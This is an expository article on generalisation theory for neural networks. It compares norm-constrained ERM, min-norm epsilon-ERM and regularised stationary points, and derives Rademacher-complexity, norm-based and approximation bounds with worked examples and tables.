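# Norm-constrained ERM, min-norm ε-ERM and regularised stationary points in the generalisation theory of neural networks

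## Three ways to say which network training returns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the known answers, called labels. In generalisation theory, a branch of machine-learning theory, researchers try to prove how well or badly the network will do on inputs outside that set.

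Such a proof needs assumptions about the data and the network. The network is harder to describe because its final weights come from a long numerical procedure and depend on the random starting weights, the step size and when training stops. Theorists often replace this procedure with a selection rule, a short mathematical condition that they assume the trained weights satisfy.

Theorists commonly use three rules to specify which network training returns. Norm-constrained empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns the network with the lowest training loss among those whose weight norm is within a fixed limit. Min-norm ε-ERM returns the network with the smallest weight norm among those whose training loss is within ε of the minimum. A regularised stationary point is any setting of the weights at which the training loss plus a penalty on large weights has zero gradient. Different rules can lead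 to different conclusions about the same architecture.

### Risk and the generalisation gap

Write θ for the list of all weights and f(θ; x) for the network's output on input x. The training set consists of n samples (xᵢ, yᵢ), independent draws from an unknown distribution. The loss on one sample is the squared loss ½(f(θ; x) − y)². Two averages of this loss matter:

L̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ½(f(θ; xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

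R(θ) = E[½(f(θ; x) − y)²]

L̂(θ) is the empirical risk, or training loss. R(θ) is the population risk, the expected loss on a fresh sample from the same distribution as the training data. We can compute L̂ from the training set, but we can't compute R because the distribution is unknown. The generalisation gap is R(θ) − L̂(θ).

Classical theory controls the gap for a whole class of functions at once. A bound that holds simultaneously for every network in a class goes by the name of uniform convergence, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why it justifies minimising the training loss. Suppose the gap is at most τ in absolute value everywhere in the class. Let θ̂ minimise L̂ over the class and let θ* minimise R over it. Then

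R(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ̂) + τ ≤ L̂(θ*) + τ ≤ R(θ*) + 2τ,

so the network with the lowest training loss is within 2τ of the best network in the class. A common way to find τ goes through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can correlate with random signs attached to the training inputs. A class that can match any pattern of signs has the highest possible complexity, and the resulting τ is useless.

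Sample complexity is the number of training samples a learning rule needs to reach a given population risk. It depends on both the rule and the learning problem, so a theorist must specify how training picks the weights before claiming that an architecture needs many samples.

### Why "any minimiser of the training loss" fails

The weakest assumption is that training returns some minimiser of L̂, no matter which. For a small class, the inequality above makes this enough. Modern networks form very large classes, and *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows how large with a short construction. A two-layer network of ReLU units, which output [z]₊ = max(z, 0), can fit any labels on n distinct inputs in d dimensions using 2n + d weights. All n units share one direction, chosen so that the inputs have different positions along it,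 which uses d weights. Each unit has its own threshold, placed just before a different input along that direction. The first input then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so one can solve for the n output weights one after another.

Fitting every training label exactly is called interpolation, and it does not by itself determine a network's predictions on other inputs. Applying the construction to the n training inputs with their correct labels and to m further inputs with wrong labels gives a network that has zero training loss but errs on all m further inputs. A bound on the population risk that holds for every minimiser must also hold for this network, so it cannot be useful.

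Real architectures have the same freedom. Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception image classifier on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, and without weight decay or any alteration of the images, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. A class that fits random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to its maximum, so uniform convergence over all settings of the weights does not explain the network's test accuracy on the true labels.

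Training can reach bad minimisers. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on randomly labelled copies of the CIFAR10 pictures. They then continued on the true labels with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the data. The network again fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 56.0%, against 84.8% from an ordinary random start. Although the bad start was deliberately constructed, the result shows that networks with zero training error can differ by almost thirty points in test accuracy on the same data and architecture. *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (2021) reports a similar spread among minimisers of deep ReLU networks on the Wine and MNIST datasets.

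When Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights, the badly started network's test accuracy recovered to 83.2%, against 87.4% from the ordinary start, though the recovery varied a good deal between runs. Zhang and colleagues had found that the same penalty made little difference from an ordinary start, raising the Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. So a weight penalty can exclude bad solutions, but ordinary training seems to avoid most of them without one. Theorists who hold that training selects networks by weight size therefore have to argue either that it penalises weight size explicitly or that it favours small weights without a penalty.

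### Measuring the size of a network by its weights

The weight norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Bounding it restricts a network even when its width is unlimited, which bounding the number of weights cannot do.

Weight decay is the practical counterpart. At every training step it shrinks the weights a little. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, trace the idea to Plaut and colleagues in 1986 and note that Hinton reported a large gain on a shape-recognition task a year later. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss, where λ > 0 sets the strength. With step size η, the form of the update that Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, analyse is

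θ ← θ − η(∇L̂(θ) + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L̂(θ).

The factor (1 − ηλ) is the shrinkage. The update stops changing θ exactly when ∇L̂(θ) + λθ = 0, and the notion of a regularised stationary point comes from this condition. The equivalence is weaker in current practice because, as Kamber and Parhi note, the state of the art is "decoupled" weight decay with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient. The shrinkage is not rescaled, so the points where this procedure stops changing θ need not be stationary points of the penalised loss.

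One can infer little about the function f from the norm of a particular θ, because many different weights express the same function. Each of the L layers of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and every layer but the last then applies [·]₊ to each entry. Since [cz]₊ = c[z]₊ for every c > 0, a network without added constants ("biases") is positively homogeneous, meaning that scaling all weights by c scales the output by cᵏ, with k = L. For the same reason, multiplying one layer by c and dividing the next by c leaves the function unchanged but can make the norm arbitrarily large.

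Weights with different norms can express the same function f. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) defines the representation cost C_L(f) as the smallest value of ‖θ‖²/L over all depth-L networks, of any width, that express f. For example, the function computed by a single unit a[wx]₊ depends only on the product aw and the sign of w. Since a² + w² ≥ 2|aw|, with equality when |a| = |w|, its representation cost is C₂ = |aw|. In general, minimising L̂(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² over weights gives the same function as minimising L̂(f) + (λL/2)C_L(f) over functions. At the minimum, weight decay therefore amounts to a preference among functions, and the architecture determines which functions have low representation cost.

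### The three rules stated formally

*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) states all three rules and uses them to compare architectures on one problem, sparse token regression. In the notation above, the rules are as follows.

**Norm-constrained ERM**, with radius B:

θ̂ ∈ argmin { L̂(θ) : ‖θ‖ ≤ B }

**Min-norm ε-ERM**, with tolerance ε ≥ 0:

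θ̂ ∈ argmin { ‖θ‖ : L̂(θ) ≤ min L̂ + ε }

**Regularised stationary point**, with penalty strength λ > 0:

∇L̂(θ̂) + λθ̂ = 0

The user must choose one constant in each rule, and theorems differ in whether that choice may depend on the target function. The definitions also vary between papers. The constraint in norm-constrained ERM can be any set of weights. For recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues add a limit on how strongly each internal state can affect the next. Parkinson and colleagues use a version of min-norm ε-ERM with a fixed ceiling on the training loss, which matches the definition above whenever the network can interpolate.

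For feedforward networks, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues impose the stationarity condition only on the first layer's weights and leave the other layers arbitrary. The set of admissible solutions is therefore larger than the formula suggests, which makes a negative result about the set stronger.

Classical theory applies directly to norm-constrained ERM, since the ball of radius B is a class that the theorist fixes before seeing the data. It does not apply directly to min-norm ε-ERM, because the norm of the network that this rule returns depends on the sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to explanations of deep learning that appeal to simple solutions, because the classical theorems concern the capacity of a class, while a small norm is a property of one model. Parkinson and colleagues solve the problem in their own setting by showing that a network of known norm meets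 the loss ceiling. The returned network then has at most that norm, up to a constant, so it lies in a ball whose radius does not depend on the sample, and uniform convergence over that ball applies.

Unlike the two ERM rules, regularised stationarity is a local condition, which one can check at a point by computing the gradient there. Besides global minimisers, the stationary points can include local minima that are not global, and saddle points, from which the objective falls in some directions and rises in others. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies all the stationary points for networks without ReLUs that learn a target matrix under a weight penalty. With two layers, every stationary point is either a global minimiser or a saddle with a direction of strict descent, but local minima that are not global can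 appear with three or more layers.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is f(x) = a·w·x, a network with one weight in each of two layers and no ReLU. Take a single training sample, x = 1 and y = 1. The training loss is ½(aw − 1)², and its minimisers are all the pairs with aw = 1, including a = 10, w = 0.1. The penalised loss is

½(aw − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + w²).

Let r = 1 − aw be the error. Setting both partial derivatives to zero gives rw = λa and ra = λw. If either weight is zero, so is the other. Otherwise, substituting one equation into the other gives r² = λ². If r = −λ, then a = −w and aw is negative, which contradicts aw = 1 − r = 1 + λ > 0. So r = λ, which gives a = w and aw = 1 − λ.

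For λ = 0.1 the non-zero stationary points are therefore a = w = √0.9 ≈ 0.949 and a = w = −√0.9. At both, the penalty reduces the prediction from 1 to 0.9, the training loss is ½(0.1)² = 0.005 and the squared norm is 1.8.

| Weights | Prediction at x = 1 | Training loss | Squared norm | Penalised loss | Stationary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = w = ±√0.9 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 1.8 | 0.095 | yes |
| a = w = ±1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | no |
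| a = 10, w = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 100.01 | 5.0005 | no |
| a = w = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

Norm-constrained ERM with B² = 1.8 minimises the training loss over the ball a² + w² ≤ 1.8. Since aw ≤ (a² + w²)/2, no network in the ball has a product aw above 0.9, and only a = w = ±√0.9 attains it, so these two points have the lowest training loss in the ball. Min-norm ε-ERM with ε = 0.005 minimises a² + w² over the pairs with aw between 0.9 and 1.1. These pairs satisfy a² + w² ≥ 2aw ≥ 1.8, with equality again only at a = w = ±√0.9. With matched constants, both ERM rules return the same two points, which are also the non-zero solutions of the stationarity condition.

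The three definitions disagree about the origin. It satisfies ∇L̂(θ) + λθ = 0, but norm-constrained ERM returns it only if B = 0, and min-norm ε-ERM returns it only if ε ≥ 0.5, which makes predicting zero an acceptable fit. At λ = 0.1 the origin is a saddle, since the penalised loss falls along a = w and rises along a = −w. Gradient descent with a small step stays on the line a = −w and converges to the origin if it starts exactly on that line, but from almost any other starting point it does not converge there.

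Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that for linear networks with one hidden layer, the origin is either a saddle or the global minimum of the penalised loss. With two or more hidden layers, it is always a local minimum, so gradient descent that starts close enough to zero converges to it.

Adding a second input coordinate shows how the rules affect predictions on a new input. Let f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with the single training input (1, 0) and label 1. The training loss does not depend on w₂, so a minimiser of the training loss can give any output on the input (0, 1). At a regularised stationary point, λw₂ = 0, so the output there is zero. Min-norm ε-ERM gives the same output, because a non-zero w₂ would increase the norm without reducing the loss. So does norm-constrained ERM with B² = 1.8, because the best fit uses all of the allowed norm. With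 B² = 4, norm-constrained ERM no longer determines the output, because a = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = √2 also fits the sample exactly and lies in the ball, but outputs about 1.41 on (0, 1).

### Assumptions about training and what follows from them

Regularised stationary points require the weakest assumption about training. If plain gradient descent with weight decay converges, it converges to such a point, whether or not that point is a global minimum. But a guarantee of good performance for every stationary point would have to cover the origin, where the network in the example predicts zero for every input. The condition is therefore better suited to proving negative results. For feedforward networks, for example, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove a lower bound on sample complexity that holds for every stationary point and every output of min-norm ε-ERM.

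The positive results, on transformers and on recurrent networks in an easier version of the problem, use norm-constrained ERM instead. Uniform convergence over the norm ball then gives an upper bound on the population risk. But the theorem assumes that training finds a network with the lowest empirical risk in the ball, and the ball's radius depends on properties of the target function that a practitioner would not know.

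Parkinson and colleagues prove that min-norm ε-ERM can fail to generalise when small weights suffice to fit the sample but the true function needs large ones, and that it can generalise when the true function has a low representation cost. They prove these results for networks of different depth and acknowledge that their analysis neglects the dynamics of optimisation. Finding the smallest-norm network that fits the data is a global optimisation problem, and the definition of min-norm ε-ERM does not imply that gradient descent solves it.

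Wang and colleagues instead follow gradient descent with weight decay from its starting point, because they hold that the class of functions alone often cannot separate solutions that perform differently on test data. They prove that gradient descent with weight decay enters a neighbourhood of the global minimisers of the training loss. They assume, among other things, that zero weights are a stationary point of the training loss and that some layer has more weights than there are label values to fit.

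## Minimising training loss within a norm limit

Norm-constrained ERM is motivated by a result for linear predictors. Suppose a predictor has the form w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ M, and every input has length at most r. For a Lipschitz loss, whose value changes at most in proportion to the change in the prediction, the generalisation gap with n training examples is at most of order Mr/√n, however many coordinates w has. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) examines whether limiting the norms of a neural network's weights can likewise give a bound that does not depend on the network's size.

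If training solves the norm-constrained ERM problem, a theorist does not need to follow it step by step or account for step sizes and random starting weights. How well the resulting network predicts then depends only on how closely the best network in the norm ball matches the target, and on how far training loss can differ from population risk anywhere in the ball. However, solving the constrained problem can be computationally hard.

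### Splitting the excess risk

Let R* be the lowest population risk that any function of the input can reach. With noisy labels R* is positive, so the natural measure of success is the excess risk R(θ̂) − R*. Let θ_B be the network with the lowest population risk in the ball, and let τ be the largest value of |R(θ) − L̂(θ)| over the ball. As for any fixed class, L̂(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ_B) implies R(θ̂) ≤ R(θ_B) + 2τ. Subtracting R* from both sides gives

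R(θ̂) − R* ≤ [R(θ_B) − R*] + 2τ.

The approximation error R(θ_B) − R* shrinks as B grows because a larger ball contains better networks. But τ grows with B, so the theorist has to choose a radius that balances the two.

The factor of 2 is loose because it allows a full τ for each of the gaps at θ_B and θ̂. The network θ_B does not depend on the sample, so L̂(θ_B) is an average of n independent losses and is close to R(θ_B) for large n. Only the gap at θ̂ needs a bound over the whole ball, because θ̂ was chosen for its low loss on the same samples.

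*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of such arguments, adds a term for imperfect training. If the optimiser stops at a network in the ball whose training loss exceeds the minimum over the ball by δ, then L̂(θ̂) − L̂(θ_B) is at most δ rather than at most zero, and the bound on the excess risk grows by δ. This term is zero for norm-constrained ERM.

### From random signs to the generalisation gap

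For a class F of functions and inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the Rademacher complexity is

Rad(F) = E sup (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ f(xᵢ),

where each ξᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the supremum runs over all f in F, and the expectation is over the signs. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, it runs from 0 for a single function to 1 for a class that matches every pattern of signs.

We can connect this quantity to τ by introducing a second sample of n fresh examples. The population risk is the expected average loss on the second sample, so the expected largest gap over the class is at most the expected largest difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples flips the sign of the i-th term in the difference but does not change the samples' joint distribution, so multiplying each term by a random sign ξᵢ does not change the expectation. Splitting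 the difference into its two parts, one for each sample, then bounds the expected largest gap by twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, use a version that holds with high probability. They assume labels between −1 and 1 and clip the network's outputs to the same range, which can only reduce the loss. For the loss ½(f − y)², their bound becomes

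τ ≤ 2 Rad(losses) + 6√(log(4/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

A contraction step replaces the complexity of the losses with that of the networks. With outputs and labels in [−1, 1], the derivative of ½(f − y)² with respect to f is at most 2 in absolute value. Fix every random sign except the last. Let A(f) be the contribution of the other samples and φ the loss on the last sample as a function of the output. Averaging over the last sign gives

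½ sup [A(f) + A(g) + φ(f(xₙ)) − φ(g(xₙ))],

where the supremum runs over pairs f, g in the class. The difference of the two losses is at most 2|f(xₙ) − g(xₙ)|. Exchanging f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged, so one can drop the absolute value. The expression is then the one that results from replacing φ(z) with 2z. Repeating the step for each sample gives Rad(losses) ≤ 2 Rad(F), and so

τ ≤ 4 Rad(F) + 6√(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

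Clipping never increases the difference between two outputs, so by the same argument one can compute Rad(F) for the unclipped networks.

### Two-layer networks of any width

Take f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ[wᵢ·x]₊, a two-layer ReLU network without biases and with any number of units. Since a² + ‖w‖² ≥ 2|a|‖w‖, every network in the ball satisfies

Σᵢ |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ ≤ ½‖θ‖² ≤ B²/2.

Write each wᵢ as its length times a unit vector uᵢ. Then

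f(x) = Σᵢ |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ · (±[uᵢ·x]₊),

with the sign of aᵢ in place of ±. The coefficients |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ are non-negative and add up to at most B²/2. Every network in the ball is therefore B²/2 times a weighted average of single units with unit-length weights, their negatives and the zero function. Such averages form the convex hull of the single units.

The sum (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) is linear in f, and a linear quantity reaches its largest value over a convex hull at one of the functions that generate the hull. So the best way to match random signs is to spend the whole norm allowance on one unit:

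Rad(F) ≤ (B²/2) · E sup |(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ [u·xᵢ]₊|, over ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

Removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2, because both signs are equally likely. Contraction then removes the ReLU, since [z]₊ never changes faster than z. What remains is the supremum of u·(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ, which is the length of the vector (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ. The expected squared length of Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ is Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ nr², because the cross terms average to zero. Altogether,

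Rad(F) ≤ 2 · (B²/2) · r/√n = B²r/√n.

The complexity bound does not depend on the number of units. A network with ten units, each with |a| = ‖w‖ = 1, has squared norm 20. For networks with squared norm at most B² = 20 and inputs of length at most r = 1, the complexity is at most 0.2 with n = 10,000 samples and at most 0.02 with n = 1,000,000.

These numbers do not bound the gap. At 95% confidence, the formula for τ gives a gap bound of about 0.89 for the smaller sample, which is uninformative because a network that always outputs zero has a loss of at most 0.5. For a million samples, τ is at most about 0.089. A guarantee of this kind needs much more data than a practitioner would expect for such a small network.

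The bound nevertheless has the right order. Two units can compute a linear function, because a[w·x]₊ − a[−w·x]₊ = a w·x. With a = ‖w‖ = B/2 the pair has squared norm B², so the ball contains every linear predictor whose weight vector has length at most B²/4. If all inputs have length r, the complexity of this smaller class is at least B²r/(4√(2n)), so the width-free bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of 4√2, about 5.7, for such inputs. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, use the same pair of units to prove a lower bound for a different matrix norm.

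A finer analysis can still give a faster rate for the excess risk. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, penalise a close relative of Σ|aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ and count the functions needed to cover the class to a given accuracy. In d input dimensions their excess risk falls as n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), compared with √(log n/n) in earlier work. For d = 10 the exponent is about 0.55. They contrast this with kernel methods, which fit a linear model on features that stay fixed during training. On the same targets, the worst-case excess risk of any kernel method can fall no faster than n^(−1/d), an exponent of 0.1 for d = 10.

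### Peeling the layers of a deep network

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so ‖θ‖² is the sum of ‖Wⱼ‖_F² over the L layers. Bounds for deep networks depend on the product M of the layers' Frobenius norms. Because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, every network in the ball satisfies

M = ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_L‖_F ≤ (B²/L)^(L/2),

which for L = 2 is the B²/2 of the previous calculation. Conversely, rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without biases until they have equal norms gives ‖θ‖² = L·M^(2/L) without changing the function. A limit on the product and a limit on the total norm therefore describe the same classes of functions.

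The standard proof peels off one layer at a time. Let h be the network below the last layer and M_L the limit on ‖W_L‖_F. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last layer can raise the sum to at most M_L times the length of (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ[h(xᵢ)]₊. Contraction removes the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2:

E sup (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ W_L[h(xᵢ)]₊ ≤ 2M_L · E sup ‖(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ h(xᵢ)‖.

Since h is a network with one fewer layer, the same step applies to it. Repeating the step until only the inputs remain gives the bound 2^L·M·r/√n, which Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved in 2015.

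The bound does not depend on width, for the same reason as with two layers. The squared length of Σᵢ ξᵢ[Wh(xᵢ)]₊ is a sum over the rows of W, and each row contributes its squared length times a factor that depends on its direction but not its length. If the total squared length of the rows is limited, the sum is largest when one row has all of it and the others are zero, so the worst case at any width is a layer with one active unit.

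The factor 2^L is the weak point. At L = 10 it is 1,024, even if every layer has norm 1. Golowich and colleagues reduced it to the order of √L by peeling inside an exponential. Let S = Σᵢ ξᵢf(xᵢ). For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

E sup S ≤ (1/t) log E sup exp(tS).

Each peeling step still doubles the expectation, but the doublings now stand inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L log 2. After the last step,

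E sup S ≤ (L log 2)/t + (1/t) log E exp(tM‖Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ‖).

The length ‖Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ‖ is at most r√n on average and rarely exceeds that by much, so the second term is at most Mr√n + tM²r²n/2. Choosing t to minimise the total and dividing by n gives

Rad(F) ≤ Mr(√(2L log 2) + 1)/√n.

For L = 10 the factor in brackets is about 4.7 instead of 1,024.

The product M remains and can be very large. If each of ten layers has Frobenius norm 2, then M = 1,024, and reducing the complexity of networks on inputs of length 1 to 0.02 takes about 58 billion samples. Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order Mr/√n for networks whose layers may apply functions more general than the coordinate-wise ReLU. Limiting only the norm of each layer therefore does not in general avoid the product.

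It is less clear whether the remaining √L factor is necessary. A chain with one unit per layer can compute only what a single unit can, so its complexity depends on M and not on L. For general networks, Golowich and colleagues remove the depth factor if they also assume that the network's output is not negligibly small. One layer's weight matrix must then be close to rank one, and a rank-one matrix passes on only a single number. The network is therefore close to a shallower network followed by a function of one variable. Their depth-free bound falls only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

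In *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, Sellke (2023) keeps the 1/√n rate but limits both the Frobenius norm of each layer's matrix and its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This replaces the factor √L with √S, where S is the sum, over depths d from 0 to L − 1, of the product of the first d layers' spectral limits divided by the product of their Frobenius limits. If each spectral limit is half the Frobenius limit, S = 1 + ½ + ¼ + … stays below 2 at any depth. However, his theorem has a constant of 15, so in this example it improves on the explicit bound of Golowich and colleagues only for networks with about 300 layers or more.

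### Which matrix norm the limit must use

The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm and can be much smaller, so a bound that used only spectral norms could be much tighter. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) prove in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that no such bound can be independent of the width in general. They consider networks u·σ(Wx) with N hidden units, where ‖u‖ is at most b, the spectral norm of W is at most s, and inputs have length at most r. If the input dimension is large enough, these networks can realise every pattern of high and low outputs, separated by a margin ε, on some set of about (bsr)²N/ε² points. In the worst case, the number of samples a learner needs for accuracy ε therefore grows in proportion to N.

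A random matrix illustrates the cause. If each entry of an N × N matrix is +1/√N or −1/√N at random, the signs cancel and the spectral norm stays below a constant for every N. The absolute value, which two ReLUs can compute, makes every entry 1/√N. This removes the cancellation and raises the spectral norm to √N. The Frobenius norm of the original matrix is already √N, so a Frobenius limit accounts for this growth in advance.

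Vardi and colleagues show that a Frobenius limit, in place of the spectral one, gives a width-free bound for any Lipschitz activation that maps zero to zero, whereas the peeling argument had needed the rescaling property of the ReLU. They also show that a spectral limit is enough when the activation is very smooth, such as a polynomial or the error function, or when the network is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small set of weights to many patches of the input.

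Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, study the case where the non-linearity is an arbitrary Lipschitz function f(Wx) that may mix the coordinates of Wx. With inputs of length at most 1 and ‖W‖_F ≤ B, the sample complexity still does not depend on the network's size, but it is exponential in B²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a single weight vector it is only of order B²/ε². With B = 2 and ε = 0.1, B²/ε² is 400, which is the order of the sample size in the vector case and of the exponent in the matrix case. The bounds above therefore rely on ordinary activations acting on each coordinate separately. Magen and Shamir also use the exponential result to derive a bound for deep networks that depends on the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the others.

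Training starts from random weights W₀, so Magen and Shamir next consider limiting the distance ‖W − W₀‖_F instead of ‖W‖_F. For a single weight vector, the choice of centre does not affect the complexity. For matrices and general Lipschitz functions, they show that no size-independent bound holds around some non-zero W₀, even one with a very small spectral norm. They recover such a bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth coordinate-wise activation. They also construct a convex prediction problem that stochastic gradient descent solves even though uniform convergence fails. Learning can therefore succeed without a small τ. Uniform convergence can also fail when networks fit noisy labels exactly.

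The Frobenius norm can grow with a matrix's rank even when the spectral norm stays fixed. A matrix of rank ρ stretches vectors along ρ perpendicular directions by factors called singular values, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If all ρ singular values equal 1, the spectral norm is 1 but the Frobenius norm is √ρ. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that for L such layers, the product bound corresponds to a sample complexity of order ρ^L.

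They replace the Frobenius norm with sums of the p-th powers of the singular values, for p between 0 and 2. At p = 2 the sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the rank. For small p their sample complexity is of order NρL² for networks of width N, up to logarithms. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 10, a ten-layer network needs on the order of a million samples, compared with ten billion under the product bound. At five layers the product bound is better, requiring 100,000 samples while the low-rank bound requires 250,000. A disadvantage of the low-rank bound is that it depends on width, unlike the product bound.

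Ledent and colleagues give a reason to expect low rank. The smallest sum of squared weights with which an L-layer linear network can express a matrix A is L times the sum of A's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. For large L, the sum of these powers is close to the rank of A, so limiting the sum of squared weights of a deep linear network is nearly the same as limiting its rank.

### How well norm-limited networks can approximate

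A small τ doesn't help if the ball contains no good network. To measure the approximation error, theorists fix a class of target functions, usually those with smoothness α, and study how fast the error falls as the norm limit grows. For α = 1, these functions change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and for larger α their derivatives also satisfy such limits.

The complexity bound itself limits the answer. Maiale and colleagues measure each layer by its largest row sum of absolute weights and limit the product over layers to K, which makes the complexity at most of order K√(L/n). Place n points on a grid in d dimensions. A function of smoothness α can rise or fall by about n^(−α/d) at each point in any pattern, so the class of smooth functions has complexity at least of that order. If networks approximated every smooth function to within E, their complexity plus E would have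 to be at least of order n^(−α/d). Choosing n so that K√(L/n) is half of that leaves

E ≥ c·(K²L)^(−α/(d−2α)),

for a constant c, provided d > 2α. In ten dimensions with α = 1 and fixed depth, the error therefore falls no faster than K^(−1/4). A class that is simple enough to generalise from few samples is for that reason unable to express every smooth function well.

Jiao and colleagues report a corresponding upper bound for ReLU networks under the same norm. A sufficiently wide network with depth logarithmic in d reaches an error of order K^(−α/(d+1)), or K^(−1/11) in the example. Squaring this error and balancing it against K/√n gives a mean squared error of order n^(−α/(d+1+2α)).

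This rate is slower than the minimax rate, n^(−2α/(2α+d)), which is the best that any method can guarantee over the whole function class. For d = 10 and α = 1, the norm-based exponent is 1/13 and the minimax exponent is 1/6, so halving the error bound takes 8,192 times as much data at the norm-based rate and 64 times as much at the minimax rate. Jiao and colleagues attribute the gap to balancing K^(−α/(d+1)) against a 1/√n bound that covers every network within the norm limit, including those that fit too badly for ERM to return. They note that, for two-layer ReLU networks, Yang and Zhou reached the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors when α < (d + 3)/2, by combining sharper approximation results with a complexity bound localised to networks near the best one.

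The Frobenius norm, which matches weight decay, gives slower approximation. Huang and colleagues limit the product of the layers' Frobenius norms to K, with an adjustment for biases, and use networks with D = 2⌈log₂(d + m)⌉ + 2 hidden layers, where m is the largest whole number below α. Their approximation error is of order

K^(−2α/(2 + d(D+1))),

which in the same example is K^(−1/56). The depth D enters because the proof places many small networks side by side, each responsible for a small region of the input space. Putting J copies side by side multiplies the Frobenius norm of each layer by about √J, and the product compounds this growth over all D + 1 layers. The largest row sum does not change when one adds copies in parallel, so the exponent under that norm does not contain the depth.

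Jiao and colleagues also measured norms in tanh networks with two hidden layers, trained without a norm limit on a two-dimensional differential equation. From the narrowest networks (width 16) to the widest (width 512), the number of weights grew by a factor of 785, while the median product of layer norms grew by a factor of 3.8 and the median relative error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%. This supports using norms rather than weight counts to measure capacity, but the problem was low-dimensional, smooth and free of noise.

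### Compositional targets

A rate such as n^(−1/13) for ten inputs becomes hopeless for a thousand, so useful guarantees need more structure than smoothness. Huang and colleagues assume that the target is a composition of simple functions, arranged in q levels, where each component depends on only a few outputs of the level below. With at most s inputs per component and smoothness α ≥ 1 throughout, they prove that norm-constrained ERM has an excess risk of order

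n^(−2α/(2q + (D+q)s + 4α)), with D = 2q⌈log₂(s + m)⌉ + 2q hidden layers.

The exponent depends on the total number of inputs d only through q. Components with smoothness below 1 worsen the rate, because each one amplifies the errors of the levels below it. For instance, if the components on two successive levels each have smoothness ½, the lower level counts as having smoothness ¼.

The proof combines the steps above. τ is of order K√(D/n) by the complexity bound of Golowich and colleagues, and the squared approximation error is a negative power of K by the approximation theorem. K is chosen to make the two equal.

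In a binary tree, every component combines two inputs and α = 1, so D = 4q and the exponent simplifies to 1/(6q + 2). The table compares this exponent with the one the same theorem gives for a general function of all d inputs.

| Inputs d | Levels q | Exponent for a tree | Exponent without structure | Extra data to halve the tree bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 256 times |
| 8 | 3 | 1/20 | 1/39 | about 1 million times |
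| 1,024 | 10 | 1/62 | 1/11,779 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ times |

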